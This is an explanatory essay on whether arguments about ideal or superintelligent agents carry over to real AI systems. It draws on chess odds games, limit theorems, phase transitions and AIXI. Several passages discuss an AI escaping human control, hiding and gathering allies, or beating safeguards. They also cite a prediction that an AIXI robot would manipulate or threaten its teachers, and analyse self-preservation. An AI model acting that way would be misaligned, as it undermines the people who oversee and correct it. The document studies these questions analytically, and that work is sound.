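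Commenters on the LessWrong version of *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* replied that Stockfish was the wrong program to test. It chooses its moves by assuming that its opponent will reply perfectly. When it is a queen down, a perfect opponent beats it whatever it does, so it doesn't set the traps that would catch a human. Volunteers have since adapted another program, Leela Chess Zero, to play with missing pieces by training it against networks that imitate human players. Lichess, the website that hosts these bots, explains that Leela will avoid an exchange even when that makes its position objectively worse. Such moves would be errors against a perfect player but win games against people, so the best possible play depends on the opponent.

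In March 2025, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the bots on his home computers, estimated how strong a human must be to break even with them at blitz (five minutes per player plus three seconds per move). The LessWrong discussion quotes his figures. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) gives estimates for classical chess, in which the human has 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move.

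| Leela starts without | Break-even at blitz (Lichess rating) | Break-even at classical (FIDE rating) |
|---|---|---|
| A knight | 3200 | about 2600, a strong grandmaster |
| A rook | 3050 | about 2400, an international master |
| The queen | 2550 | no estimate |

The two rating scales differ. Very few people have a Lichess blitz rating above 3000, and Magnus Carlsen's was 3131, so by these estimates even he would lose a blitz match to Leela if Leela started without a knight. The figure for queen odds is probably now too low, since *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* reports that a new network made the queen-odds bot about 50 points stronger in December 2025.

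Match results fit these estimates. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, lost 14 to 2 when Leela started without a knight, and then 9.5 to 4.5 when it started without a rook, according to Kaufman in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to outscore Leela over 30 games in which Leela started without its queen and the player started without a knight. Several grandmasters tried and failed before Jeffery Xiong won the prize with a score of 20 to 14.

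Human players do much better against Leela when they have more time. At blitz without a rook, Leela won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters from the world's top 50. In the classical games in Jerusalem, it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, but against much weaker players, with an average rating of 2166. Leela played quickly in both. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that the longer games are worth about 600 rating points to the human players. The Jerusalem result is more reliable because the players were competing for prize money and the organizers guarded against cheating. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* says that casual online games probably overstate the bots' strength, since people may stop playing once they start to win.

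Titotal was right that a large enough material advantage can beat superior skill, but the advantage needed was much larger than the Stockfish games suggested. Experts underestimated it too. Kaufman wrote in March 2025, "We keep blowing by what we thought those limits were."

These numbers don't carry over to conflicts outside chess, where nobody knows what would be equivalent to a queen. Titotal accepts that the real world favors the smarter side in ways chess doesn't, because it allows secrets, new technology and betrayal. Commenters added that a smart agent with few resources would hide, make allies and gather strength first, rather than start a fight it was likely to lose. They also said that, unlike a chess player, it wouldn't have to wait for its opponent to move.

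Other differences favor people. If people caught a hostile AI early, it might face all the world's armies while still depending on humans for electricity and hardware. Leela could see the whole board, and its developers could learn what worked from over a million games against humans. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* quotes researchers who expect an AI trying to escape human control to get little practice, because one failed attempt could expose it. People can also try to get more time to think. In Jerusalem, extra time let players below master level win games against a program that beats grandmasters at blitz.

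## What a limit tells us about finite cases

Chess players know roughly how much skill makes up for a missing queen because they have played the games. People who make limit arguments about AI usually have no such measurements. They reason about an agent of enormous ability, then apply the conclusion to agents that someone might build. Mathematicians and physicists also reason from extreme cases to ordinary ones, and they know a good deal about when this works.

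Let c stand for an agent's capability, and P(c) for the probability that an agent with that capability does B. One way to make a limit argument precise is to claim that P(c) tends to 1 as c grows. This means that you can choose any margin, however small, and beyond some level of capability P(c) will stay within that margin of 1:

for every ε > 0 there is a C such that P(c) > 1 − ε whenever c > C

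C is the onset for the margin ε, the level from which the conclusion approximately holds. The definition requires only that there is such a level, which could be anywhere. For example, c/(c + 10) and c/(c + 1,000,000) both tend to 1:

| Capability c | c/(c + 10) | c/(c + 1,000,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0.999 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.99999 | 0.5 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.9999999 | 0.99 |

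An agent with a capability of 100 will probably do B if the first formula is right, but almost certainly won't if the second is. The probability of B reaches 99 percent at a capability of 990 under the first formula and 99 million under the second.

We could infer nothing about P(100) even from a proof that P(c) tends to 1, because the probability could fall before it rose. A rising probability doesn't guarantee a limit of 1 either, since c/(2c + 20) increases forever but never reaches one-half.

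The onset is even harder to state because capability, c, has no agreed scale. Relabeling the scale so that 100 becomes 1,000,000 doesn't change a limit of 1, but it changes the value of c at each onset. To say when a conclusion starts to hold, its defender has to tie capability to something measurable, such as a chess rating, an amount of computing power or success at a list of tasks.

### Which grows first

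An agent's success also depends on what it is up against. Suppose the probability that it gets its way is c/(c + m), where m is the strength of whatever opposes it, such as a safeguard or a rival. Real conflicts need not follow this formula, but it shows how much can depend on which quantity grows:

- If m stays fixed while c grows, the probability tends to 1.
- If c stays fixed while m grows, it tends to 0.
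- If c and m grow together and stay equal, it is always 1/2.

The claim that any given safeguard fails against a capable enough agent is therefore compatible with the claim that a strong enough safeguard stops any given agent. What happens in practice depends on how the agent's capability, c, and the safeguard's strength, m, grow together. If c is always nine times m, the agent succeeds 90 percent of the time, however large both become. The agent's chance of success tends to 1 if m grows only as fast as the square root of c, and to 0 if m grows as fast as the square of c.

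In mathematical terms, the order of the limits matters. Someone who answers each new precaution by imagining a more capable AI is taking c to infinity while holding m fixed. That may be the right way to think about a lock that nobody will ever improve. But developers can use each AI system to help build the safeguards for the next, so m may rise with c, and then the argument requires an estimate of both.

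### Early and late onsets

Mathematics has cases where an enormous amount of finite evidence suggests a false conclusion. The prime-counting function, π(x), is the number of primes up to x, and the logarithmic integral, li(x), estimates it very well. There are 50,847,534 primes below a billion, and li(x) is too high by only about 1,700. Wherever anyone has computed both, li(x) has been larger. But in 1914 J. E. Littlewood proved that the order reverses infinitely often, so neither function stays larger, even though their ratio tends to 1. The lowest known region where li(x) is smaller, which Carter Bays and Richard Hudson found in 2000, is near 10^316.

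Methods of multiplication illustrate the opposite problem, in which a result proven for very large numbers may not help with any number people use. The method children learn takes about n² steps to multiply two n-digit numbers. In 1960 Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that no method could do fundamentally better, but within a week a student, Anatoly Karatsuba, found one that takes about n^1.585. According to Scientific American's *Mathematicians still don't know the fastest way to multiply numbers* (2026), Karatsuba's method is slower for short numbers because it has extra overhead. The programming language Python switches to it at about 630 digits, which is low enough to matter in everyday computing.

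In 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found a method for multiplying two n-bit integers in on the order of n log n steps. Computer scientists call such a method "galactic" if it is faster only for numbers too long to occur in practice. The proof in their paper, *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*, uses the new method only for numbers of at least 2^(1729^12) bits, and any ordinary method below that. Since 1729^12 is about 7 × 10^38, this threshold would have about 2 × 10^38 digits if written out, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80.

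However, this threshold comes from the proof, not from timing the two methods. Harvey and van der Hoeven did not try to produce a practical algorithm, and they sketch changes that would let them replace 1729 with 9. If the threshold formula stayed the same, the threshold would then have about 85 billion digits, which is still absurdly large but much smaller. A proof may give an enormous threshold only because its authors had no reason to look for a lower one.

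Until October 2026, most experts thought n log n steps was the best possible for integer multiplication, although *Machine-Verifying Toom-Cook Multiplication with Integer Evaluation Points* (2026) notes that nobody had proved it. OpenAI then published an AI-generated algorithm that takes on the order of n(log n)^(1−ε) steps, for some small positive ε. In *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, Harvey (2026) remarks that, unlike this one, most of OpenAI's other surprising results "were at least supposed to be true."

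The improvement is a factor of (log n)^ε, which grows very slowly. If ε were 0.01, the new method would, ignoring overhead, be about 4 percent faster on numbers of 2^64 bits, and twice as fast only on numbers of about 2^(10^30) bits. The same release included a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into frequencies. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, calls it faster "in some VERY theoretical sense." In November OpenAI went further and proved that, in a standard model of computation, the minimum number of steps for N samples is close to N times the square root of log N (Maier 2026, *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*). For a million samples, that is between a fifth and a quarter of N log N, again ignoring overhead.

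According to Vitalik Buterin's *What AI math is like* (2026), most of the new AI-discovered algorithms appear to be galactic, but not all. To tell which ones are, you need to know their overhead as well as how they behave as n grows without bound.

### Singular limits

Even a finite case very close to the limit can differ from it in kind. The physicist Michael Berry's *Singular Limits* (2002) illustrates this with a maggot in an apple. Finding a whole maggot after you take a bite is unpleasant, but finding half is worse, and finding a third is worse still, because you have eaten more of it. The limit is singular because the discovery gets worse as the fraction shrinks toward zero, but finding no maggot at all is the best outcome. Someone who had only eaten perfect apples, and expected an apple with a hundredth of a maggot to be almost as good, would be making the kind of mistake that worries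 critics of limit arguments.

Berry thinks most limits in physics are singular. For example, when light waves from two flashlights overlap on a wall, they form stripes whose brightness varies from zero to four times that of a single flashlight. As the wavelength gets shorter, the stripes keep their contrast but crowd closer together, until an eye or a detector registers only their average, which is twice the brightness of one flashlight. The rule that two flashlights are twice as bright as one therefore holds only when the stripes are too fine to be seen separately.

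Phase transitions, such as water boiling or a magnet flipping, are the most disputed example. Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, describes a simplified magnet made of N tiny parts in an outside magnetic field of strength x. Its magnetization runs from −1, when it points fully one way, to +1, when it points fully the other way:

- −1 if x is below −1/N
- N × x if x is between −1/N and 1/N
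- +1 if x is above 1/N

With 10 parts, the magnet changes direction gradually as the field goes from −0.1 to 0.1. With 10^23 parts, which is closer to a real magnet, the change happens between −10^−23 and 10^−23, and no instrument could distinguish it from a sudden jump. Only an infinite magnet really jumps, but the more parts a finite magnet has, the closer the steepness of its change comes to that of the infinite one.

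This example also has no single size at which finite magnets start behaving like the infinite one at every field strength. At any given nonzero field strength, a large enough magnet behaves exactly like the infinite one, but every finite magnet behaves differently in some weaker nonzero field. At x = 1/(2N), for instance, the finite magnet is half magnetized, while the infinite one is fully magnetized.

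The order of limits also matters for magnets, which lose their magnetization above a critical temperature. Batterman (2004), in *Critical Phenomena and Breaking Drops*, points out that the equations give a sharp transition if you first let the number of parts go to infinity and then let the temperature approach the critical value. If you take the temperature limit first, they give no sharp transition for any finite number of parts.

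### The limit of a property and the property of a limit

A limit argument about AI often describes an ideal agent and treats real agents as imperfect versions of it. The philosopher of science John Norton shows why this step needs checking. *Approximation and Idealization* (Norton, 2011) distinguishes the limit of a property, which is the value the property approaches as a system grows, from the property of the limit system, which is the property the infinite system itself has.

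He illustrates the difference with three ways to enlarge a ball of radius 1. You can stretch it into a capsule, which is a cylinder with a rounded cap on each end. You can stretch it into an ellipsoid, which tapers along its whole length. Or you can inflate it evenly in every direction. He asks how each changes the ratio of surface area to volume. In the table, "size" means the length of the capsule's cylinder, half the length of the ellipsoid, or the radius of the ball.

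| Shape | Ratio at size 10 | Ratio at size 100 | Limit of the ratio | Ratio for the infinite shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule | 2.12 | 2.01 | 2 | 2 (infinite cylinder) |
| Ellipsoid | 2.37 | 2.356 | 3π/4, or about 2.356 | 2 (infinite cylinder) |
| Ball | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0 | no such shape |

As a capsule gets longer, its ratio of surface area to volume approaches that of an infinite cylinder, so you can learn about long capsules by studying the cylinder. A ball's ratio tends to 0 as it grows, but there can't be an infinite ball with that ratio, because every point on a ball's surface must be the same finite distance from its center. An ellipsoid also turns into an infinite cylinder as it is stretched, but the cylinder's ratio is 2, and the ellipsoid's never gets close to 2.

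The ellipsoid and the capsule differ because of their ends. As the capsule gets longer, its caps stay the same size and become a smaller part of the whole, but the ellipsoid's taper stretches along with it. Halfway from the center to the tip, the ellipsoid is about 13 percent thinner than at the center, whatever its length. The infinite cylinder has no taper, because any fixed stretch near the middle gets straighter as the ellipsoid lengthens, and the tapering parts move off to infinity. So the limit system can lack a feature that every finite system has in the same proportion.

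Some infinite systems differ more seriously from finite ones. A finite row of weights joined by springs, all at rest, stays at rest until something disturbs it. If the row is infinite, the equations also allow it to start moving for no reason, which violates the conservation of energy. Physicists who use such models add conditions to rule this out. Norton concludes that when an infinite system behaves differently from the finite ones, physicists correct the infinite one.

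### Does anyone need the infinite system?

*Infinite Idealizations in Science*, by Fletcher, Palacios and colleagues, quotes the physicist Leo Kadanoff as writing that "the existence of a phase transition requires an infinite system." His reason was that physicists calculate the properties of a finite magnet from a finite sum of exponentials, and such a sum always gives smooth curves. Yet the water in a kettle has a finite number of molecules and still goes through a phase transition when it boils.

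Batterman takes Kadanoff's side. He argues that the world contains real discontinuities, such as a drop breaking off from a dripping faucet, and that a theory has to represent them as discontinuities. A finite model can come numerically close, but he considers this insufficient: "Smooth curves are smooth no matter how sharp they appear." He therefore considers the infinite system indispensable for understanding what happens at the critical temperature, even though no actual system is infinite.

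Butterfield replies that a weaker but still vivid form of the behavior appears before the limit, and that only this weaker form is physically real. Norton adds that establishing that boiling water jumps discontinuously would refute the theory that water consists of finitely many molecules. On his account, physicists explain phase transitions using the limits of finite systems' properties and never need the infinite system.

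Batterman later softened his view. In a 2010 passage that Butterfield quotes, he admits to having spoken "rather sloppily" of genuine singularities and says it is better to think of a qualitative change at a given scale. In *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, Luo and Chua (2026) consider his worry about infinite idealizations "largely mitigated" by the work of Butterfield, Norton and others.

Butterfield and Norton have the better case when the aim is to predict what finite systems do. The infinite model is useful for kettles because large finite systems behave almost like it, and we would have no reason to trust it otherwise. But a pattern can still be easiest to notice and understand in an infinite model, and the same may be true of an imagined superintelligence.

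Sometimes we can work out exactly how soon the behavior appears. One of Butterfield's examples is a roulette wheel that Henri Poincaré analyzed. Divide the wheel into N equal arcs, alternately red and black, and suppose that some unknown bias makes it more likely to stop in some places than others. If the bias changes gradually around the wheel, each red arc is about as likely as the black arc next to it, so the probability of red tends to one-half as N grows. If the probability density never changes faster than M per radian, then a short calculation gives

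|P(red) − 1/2| ≤ π²M/N

For a wheel whose probability density follows a cosine curve from a peak at one point to zero at the opposite point, M is about 0.16, so 36 arcs are enough to guarantee a probability of red within 5 percentage points of one-half. Unlike the bare claim about P(c), this argument has an explicit assumption about the bias and an onset that a real wheel can reach.

### A checklist for limit arguments

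These examples suggest some questions to ask about a limit argument. Fletcher and colleagues list perfectly rational agents alongside point masses among the idealizations that scientists use, so the comparison with physics has some basis, but it is still an analogy. Physicists can count molecules and often know the equations that govern them, whereas nobody has an equation for how behavior changes with intelligence. Unless someone has established that relationship for a particular kind of agent, we can use these questions to identify what a limit argument still needs, but not to refute it.

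1. Does the limit exist? The order of π(x) and li(x) never settles, and the ball has no infinite version. "More capable" could mean faster, better informed or better at planning, and behavior might settle down as one of these grows but not another. If the agent faces opposition, the result may also depend on whether the opposition grows.

2. How fast do real cases approach it? A Go program that could search every continuation would play perfectly. But KataGo often lost to the ring trick even when it searched very deeply. A defender should give an onset, or at least some evidence that it is within reach, and should say whether it is the same in every situation. For the magnet, it depended on the strength of the field.

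3. What else changes on the way? In *Infinite Idealizations* (Norton, 2012), the example is heat passing from a warm object to a cooler one. The smaller the difference in temperature, the less energy becomes unavailable for useful work, but the longer the transfer takes. Make the difference a thousand times smaller, and the same heat takes a thousand times as long. At the limit, the waste is zero, but the two objects are at the same temperature, so no heat passes at all. An agent that weighs its options ever more thoroughly might similarly make fewer mistakes but act later and later. Models can also stop being realistic along the way. If you keep dividing the roulette wheel, the arcs eventually become smaller than atoms. That doesn't undermine Poincaré's result, because the probability gets close to one-half long before then.

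4. Is the ideal agent really the limit of real ones? An ideal agent, such as the mathematical agent AIXI, which has unlimited computing power, might be to real agents what the infinite cylinder is to a long capsule. Or it might be what the cylinder is to a long ellipsoid, and lack a flaw that real agents keep in the same proportion however capable they become. Luo and Chua argue that scientists can check an idealization without a complete description of reality, by comparing it with something somewhat more realistic. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as if they took up no space and exerted no forces on each other. A later equation puts both back in, and it shows that the simple law works well at low pressure and high temperature. The same test for an ideal agent would be to limit its memory, time or information and see whether it still does B. Where nobody can do that mathematically,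 Luo and Chua also accept comparisons with a different kind of model or with measurements, which for agents would mean watching what existing AI systems do.

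## Agents with unlimited computing power

An ideal agent has to be defined before we can study how limits on its memory or time change it. Theorists have given detailed definitions of agents that nobody could ever build, and they usually use computer chess to show why such definitions are useful.

### Perfect chess on an impossible computer

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a touring chess "automaton", must contain a human player. He was right, but one of his reasons was that no machine could play chess. He wrote that each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last, whereas nothing in a chess position determines the next move.

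Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described a procedure that Poe had not thought of. The machine considers every legal move, every reply, and so on until each line of play ends in a win, a loss or a draw. It then works backward from the endings to find the best move. Every game must end under the rules, so the search always finishes.

Shannon knew that nobody could run this program. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a move and a reply give about 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10^120. He estimated that a machine checking a million lines of play per second would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move, though his figures imply about 10^106. So he sketched a practical program that looks a few moves ahead and estimates how good the resulting positions are. Deep Blue beat the world champion 47 years later, after programmers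 had developed new ideas such as alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move.

Researchers at MIRI argue that if you don't know how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power, you don't know how to solve it with less, because any program that runs on a small computer also runs on a huge one. Nobody can yet write a program that would be a safe superintelligence even on an infinitely fast computer, so faster computers alone won't solve the problem of AI safety. A complete definition of an agent also makes it easier to criticize, because if somebody proves that the agent would do harm, its designer can't answer that they meant something else.

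The argument is valid as a claim about what people know how to design, but it doesn't show that a bounded agent behaves like an unbounded one. Shannon himself imagined a game in which two players of unlimited intellect sit down, look at the pieces for a moment, and then either agree to a draw or one of them resigns. Anyone who used these players to predict Deep Blue's behavior would have wrongly expected it to end the game before the first move.

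A solution that assumes unlimited computing power can also leave out the hard part of a problem. For example, an AI could check that a successor it designs is safe by simulating the successor exactly. To do that, the AI would have to be larger than its successor, even though the usual reason for building a successor is to get something more capable.

### AIXI, step by step

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, an agent that does for environments in general what Shannon's program does for chess, but without knowing the rules beforehand. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls the theory built around it "today's best understanding of machine (super) intelligence in the limit."

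AIXI lives for a fixed number of cycles. In each one it takes an action, then receives an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, which is a number. It tries to collect as much total reward as possible. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, explains how it chooses an action:

1. It treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about the world. Each program takes AIXI's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards.
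2. It discards every program that disagrees with what has happened so far.
3. It gives each remaining program a weight of 2^(−length), with the length in bits. One extra bit halves the weight, so simple explanations count for more.
4. It works out how much future reward each possible plan would earn according to each program, and averages the results using the weights. A plan can include different responses to different observations.
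5. It takes the first action of the best plan, sees what happens, and starts again.

Hutter's formula puts all of this on one line. The braces show what each maximum or sum ranges over:

aₖ = argmax{aₖ} Σ{oₖrₖ} … max{aₘ} Σ{oₘrₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) Σ{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

- aₖ, oₖ and rₖ are the action, observation and reward in the current cycle, k, and m is the last cycle.
- rₖ + … + rₘ is the total reward from now on.
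- q is a program, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits.
- U is a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. U(q, a₁…aₘ) is what q outputs when AIXI takes the actions a₁ to aₘ.
- The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that would produce a particular series of observations and rewards. The series includes the past, so programs that got the past wrong drop out.
- Each max is a choice by AIXI, and each Σ before the rewards averages over what the world might do next. "Argmax" means the action that gives the maximum.

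Suppose AIXI is in its last cycle and can press one of two buttons, and only two programs still fit its experience. A 10-bit program predicts a reward of 1 for the left button and 0 for the right. A 12-bit program predicts a reward of 0 for the left button and 3 for the right. The shorter program has four times the weight, so AIXI gives it a probability of 80 percent. The expected reward is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the left button and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for the right, so AIXI presses left.

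AIXI considers infinitely many programs, and no computer can calculate its choices exactly. A computer could produce guesses that eventually settle on the right action, but in general it could not tell when they had settled. Rough approximations work on small problems. Hutter reports that one learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without anyone giving it the rules.

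Hutter has also used AIXI to make limit arguments. He asks how a robot with an AIXI brain would behave in human society, and guesses that it would probably improve itself and manipulate or threaten its teachers to get more reward. He presents these as open questions, but thinks mathematicians could eventually answer them because AIXI is completely defined.

### The choice of programming language

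The definition doesn't specify a programming language, and a program's length depends on the language it is written in. In the formula, the language is part of U, which can be any universal Turing machine. If another language could express the 12-bit program in 11 bits, while the 10-bit program stayed the same length, the odds would be two to one in favor of the 10-bit program. The left button would then be worth about 0.67 and the right button 1, so AIXI would press right.

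For an agent that only predicts, the choice of universal machine matters little in the long run. Any universal machine can run programs written for another by using a translator of fixed length, so changing machines adds at most a fixed number of errors. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI has no such guarantee. A predictor finds out when it is wrong, but an agent with a false belief about some action may never take that action, and so never discover the mistake.

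Leike and Hutter's main example is the "dogmatic prior". A prior is the set of probabilities an agent starts with, which for AIXI depends on U. For any policy that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing, they construct a U that gives a large weight to a world they call hell. This world looks completely ordinary as long as the agent follows the policy, but once the agent does anything else, it gets a reward of 0 forever, on a scale from 0 to 1.

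AIXI's prior can give hell a probability of 1/(1 + ε), for any small ε. If ε is 0.1, that is about 91 percent. The expected reward for disobeying is then at most 0.09, the remaining 9 percent times the maximum reward of 1. As long as AIXI expects a reward of more than 0.1 from doing nothing, it does nothing. Its experience can't change this, because hell and the ordinary world look the same to an agent that obeys.

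AIXI can therefore follow almost any policy, however foolish. In Leike and Hutter's example, the agent guesses a sequence of bits and gets a reward for each correct guess. If a policy gets one bit in three right, an AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior does too, which is worse than tossing a coin. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a prior that stops AIXItl, a version with limits on program length and running time, from taking any action.

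Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these choices of U are unnatural, but point out that nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. A simple test, such as how easily a machine can run ordinary programs, would not exclude the bad ones. When ε is 0.001, the dogmatic machine needs only 10 extra bits to run anything written for the ordinary machine. AIXI does better in some settings. If it cares only about its next reward, for example, the threat of hell doesn't deter it, and it predicts sequences well.

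Hutter had earlier proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter prove that every policy, even one that does nothing, is Pareto optimal when the environments include all computable ones. For any two policies that choose differently at some point, there is an environment that gives the maximum reward forever to an agent that makes the first policy's choice there, and nothing to an agent that makes the second's. So no policy can do at least as well as a different one in every environment.

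A different standard averages an agent's performance over all environments, giving simpler ones more weight. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it and the scorer use the same universal Turing machine U, but it scores close to the minimum with an unlucky combination of machines. More exploration would help an agent discover that its prior is wrong, but Leike and Hutter note that the known way to guarantee enough exploration requires the agent to do things it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

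In a limit argument, then, unlimited computing power, flawless reasoning and a known goal aren't enough to determine what an agent will do. "AIXI would do B" is incomplete without specifying U, and there is a U for which AIXI avoids B as long as avoiding it yields tolerably high reward. A real AI also starts with expectations, which come from its design and training, so predicting whether it will do B requires an assumption about what it expects to happen if it does.

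### The anvil problem

AIXI is also not part of the world it acts on. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares it to somebody playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls agents of this kind "dualistic". AIXI considers only worlds that a computer could simulate exactly. No computer can simulate AIXI exactly, so none of those worlds contains AIXI.

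*Anvil Problem* quotes Yudkowsky's prediction that AIXI would eventually drop an anvil on its own head "just to see what happens". AIXI can learn that anvils flatten things, but it can't represent the possibility that an anvil would stop it from choosing, because its formula assumes that it will keep choosing the best action until the last cycle, whatever happens in the world.

Self-preservation is among the standard predictions about capable agents, but AIXI, which is as capable as an agent can be by the usual theoretical measure, can't represent the machine it would need to protect. A much weaker agent can represent its own machine if it has a model of its hardware. In this respect AIXI is like the infinite cylinder, which lacks a feature that every finite ellipsoid has. The prediction of self-preservation depends on the agent knowing what it is, and more computing power doesn't supply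 that knowledge.

Hutter has maintained that AIXI would not drop the anvil. He argues that people long believed in immaterial souls and still mostly managed to look after their bodies. He and Wyeth disagreed because they were using slightly different definitions of AIXI. The definitions differ in how AIXI interprets its past when something has interfered with its actions, such as engineers adjusting its hardware.

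In Wyeth's original version, AIXI treats the interference as if a friend had been playing the game badly and then handed over the controller. The friend's mistakes reveal nothing about how the game works, so AIXI doesn't learn that it is vulnerable. In the other version, AIXI recalculates which actions it would have taken and notices that the world didn't respond as if it had taken them. If engineers first tamper with its hardware in small, harmless ways, it can learn that physical damage spoils the effects of its choices. It should then avoid the anvil, although it still can't represent itself as a computer. The two versions make the same choices when nothing interferes with them, so even specifying U would not have settled whether AIXI would avoid the anvil.

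Whether AIXI seeks or avoids death can also depend on the range of rewards its designers choose. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) treats death as a permanent state with a reward of 0. If the rewards for living run from 0 to 1, no outcome is worse than death. But if the designers subtract 1 from each of these rewards, so that they run from −1 to 0, death is at least as good as any life. The paper proves that a version of AIXI that already knows how its world works will then seek to die. The subtraction matters because the reward for death stays at 0, though we usually assume that subtracting the same amount from every reward has no effect.

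### The best program for a given machine

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian propose an alternative to the ideal of perfect rationality. A perfectly rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility at every moment, as if calculating took no time. No real machine can do this for most problems. A chess program on a personal computer could start Shannon's search, but it would lose on time long before it had chosen a move.

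Russell and Subramanian therefore ask which *program* would do best on a particular machine. Let V be the average utility that results in some set of environments, E:

- Perfect rationality: choose the behavior f that maximizes V(f, E), among all conceivable behaviors.
- Bounded optimality: choose the program l that maximizes V(l, M, E), among the programs that machine M can run.

A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can run an enormous but finite number of programs, so at least one of them must have the best average results at tournament chess. Nobody knows which program that is.

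In one example, an agent can use a procedure that takes 5 seconds and gives an answer worth 0.5, or one that takes 7 seconds and gives an answer worth 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the first 10 seconds, and an unfinished answer is worth nothing. The 5-second procedure finishes in time half the time, for an average value of 0.25, while the 7-second procedure does so 30 percent of the time, for an average of 0.21. An agent with unlimited computing power would always use the 7-second procedure because its answer is better, but this machine should use the 5-second one. The 7-second procedure has the higher average only on a machine more than 1.2 times as fast. Arguments about what happens in the limit usually don't include an exact threshold like this.

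Russell and Subramanian also tested designs for a mail-sorting machine, which has to read each address before the next letter arrives. The best design ran quick programs first and then slower ones, so it usually had some answer ready. It performed about 7 percent better than the best single program on the same hardware. An unbounded agent doesn't need rough answers like these, or more computing power, at least for its own thinking, although computing power is a standard example of something any capable agent would want.

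Sometimes the two ideals predict opposite behavior. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray. Suppose they play a known number of rounds. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Unbounded players in equilibrium therefore betray each other in every round. But Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman about players that are finite automata, simple machines with a fixed number of internal states. If that number isn't too large, there is an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate. A small enough automaton, for instance, can't count the rounds, so it can't treat the last one differently. The number of states the theorem allows grows exponentially with the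 number of rounds, so even very large automata can cooperate in a long game.

Bounded optimality is still an ideal, because developers rarely find the best program for a machine. Even a program that does best on average can fail badly in unusual cases. KataGo's developers had plenty of computing power, and a better program for the same hardware would have protected its rings. Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard, which accepts a program if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it would do at least as well as any other program on the original machine.

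### Attempts to narrow the gap

Some recent work treats the unbounded agent as part of its world. Wyeth and Hutter examine a simple version in which AIXI predicts its own actions along with everything else. They prove that it can fail to learn even a world that just repeats its actions back to it, if an adversary picks those actions. They don't know whether this would happen if AIXI chose its own actions. They prefer an approach from MIRI that uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that can answer questions about programs that use the device themselves. This lets AIXI consider worlds that contain agents like itself. However, the agent still has unlimited computing power, so they don't know what the model implies about an AI that improves itself.

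In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) extend this approach to groups of agents that predict one another. Their agents treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. If such an agent plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it expects the copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates. Standard game theory also describes idealized agents, but its rational player betrays even an exact copy of itself.

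Other researchers start with agents whose computing power is limited. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that AIXI's definition ignores the work an agent saves by reusing the results of earlier calculations. It limits the total work an agent can spend on reading observations, choosing what to compute and updating beliefs. *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (2026) models how people learn patterns by keeping AIXI's idea that hypotheses are programs but limiting memory and the search for programs.

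*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent that does well enough on deep enough goals must have learned a model of its environment, even if the agent is imperfect. The better the agent does and the deeper its goals, the more accurate the model must be. The theorem uses one number to limit how much more often the agent may fail than an optimal agent would, and another for the greatest depth of goal, roughly the number of steps, at which that limit holds. To apply the theorem to a real system, researchers can try to measure both numbers.

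## What intelligence cannot predict or compute

An agent can have an excellent model of its environment and still be unable to predict what will happen there. Heninger and Johnson point out that a superintelligence could fail to outdo people at a task because the task is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or so hard that no agent could do it well. They call the second case a low ceiling and argue that chaos creates many of them. Limits on computation and evidence create others.

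### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every 1.5 days. If the measurements that go into the forecast have an error of e₀, then after t days the forecast has an error of

e₀ × 2^(t/1.5)

If the forecast becomes useless when its error reaches E, it lasts for

T = 1.5 × log₂(E/e₀) days

Halving the measurement error e₀ adds a day and a half to the forecast, however small e₀ already was. Measurements 1,000 times more precise add about 15 days, because 1,000 is about ten doublings. Another 15 days would require measurements a million times more precise than the original ones. Laplace's imagined intellect avoids this problem only because it knows the position of everything exactly, and no real instrument measures anything exactly.

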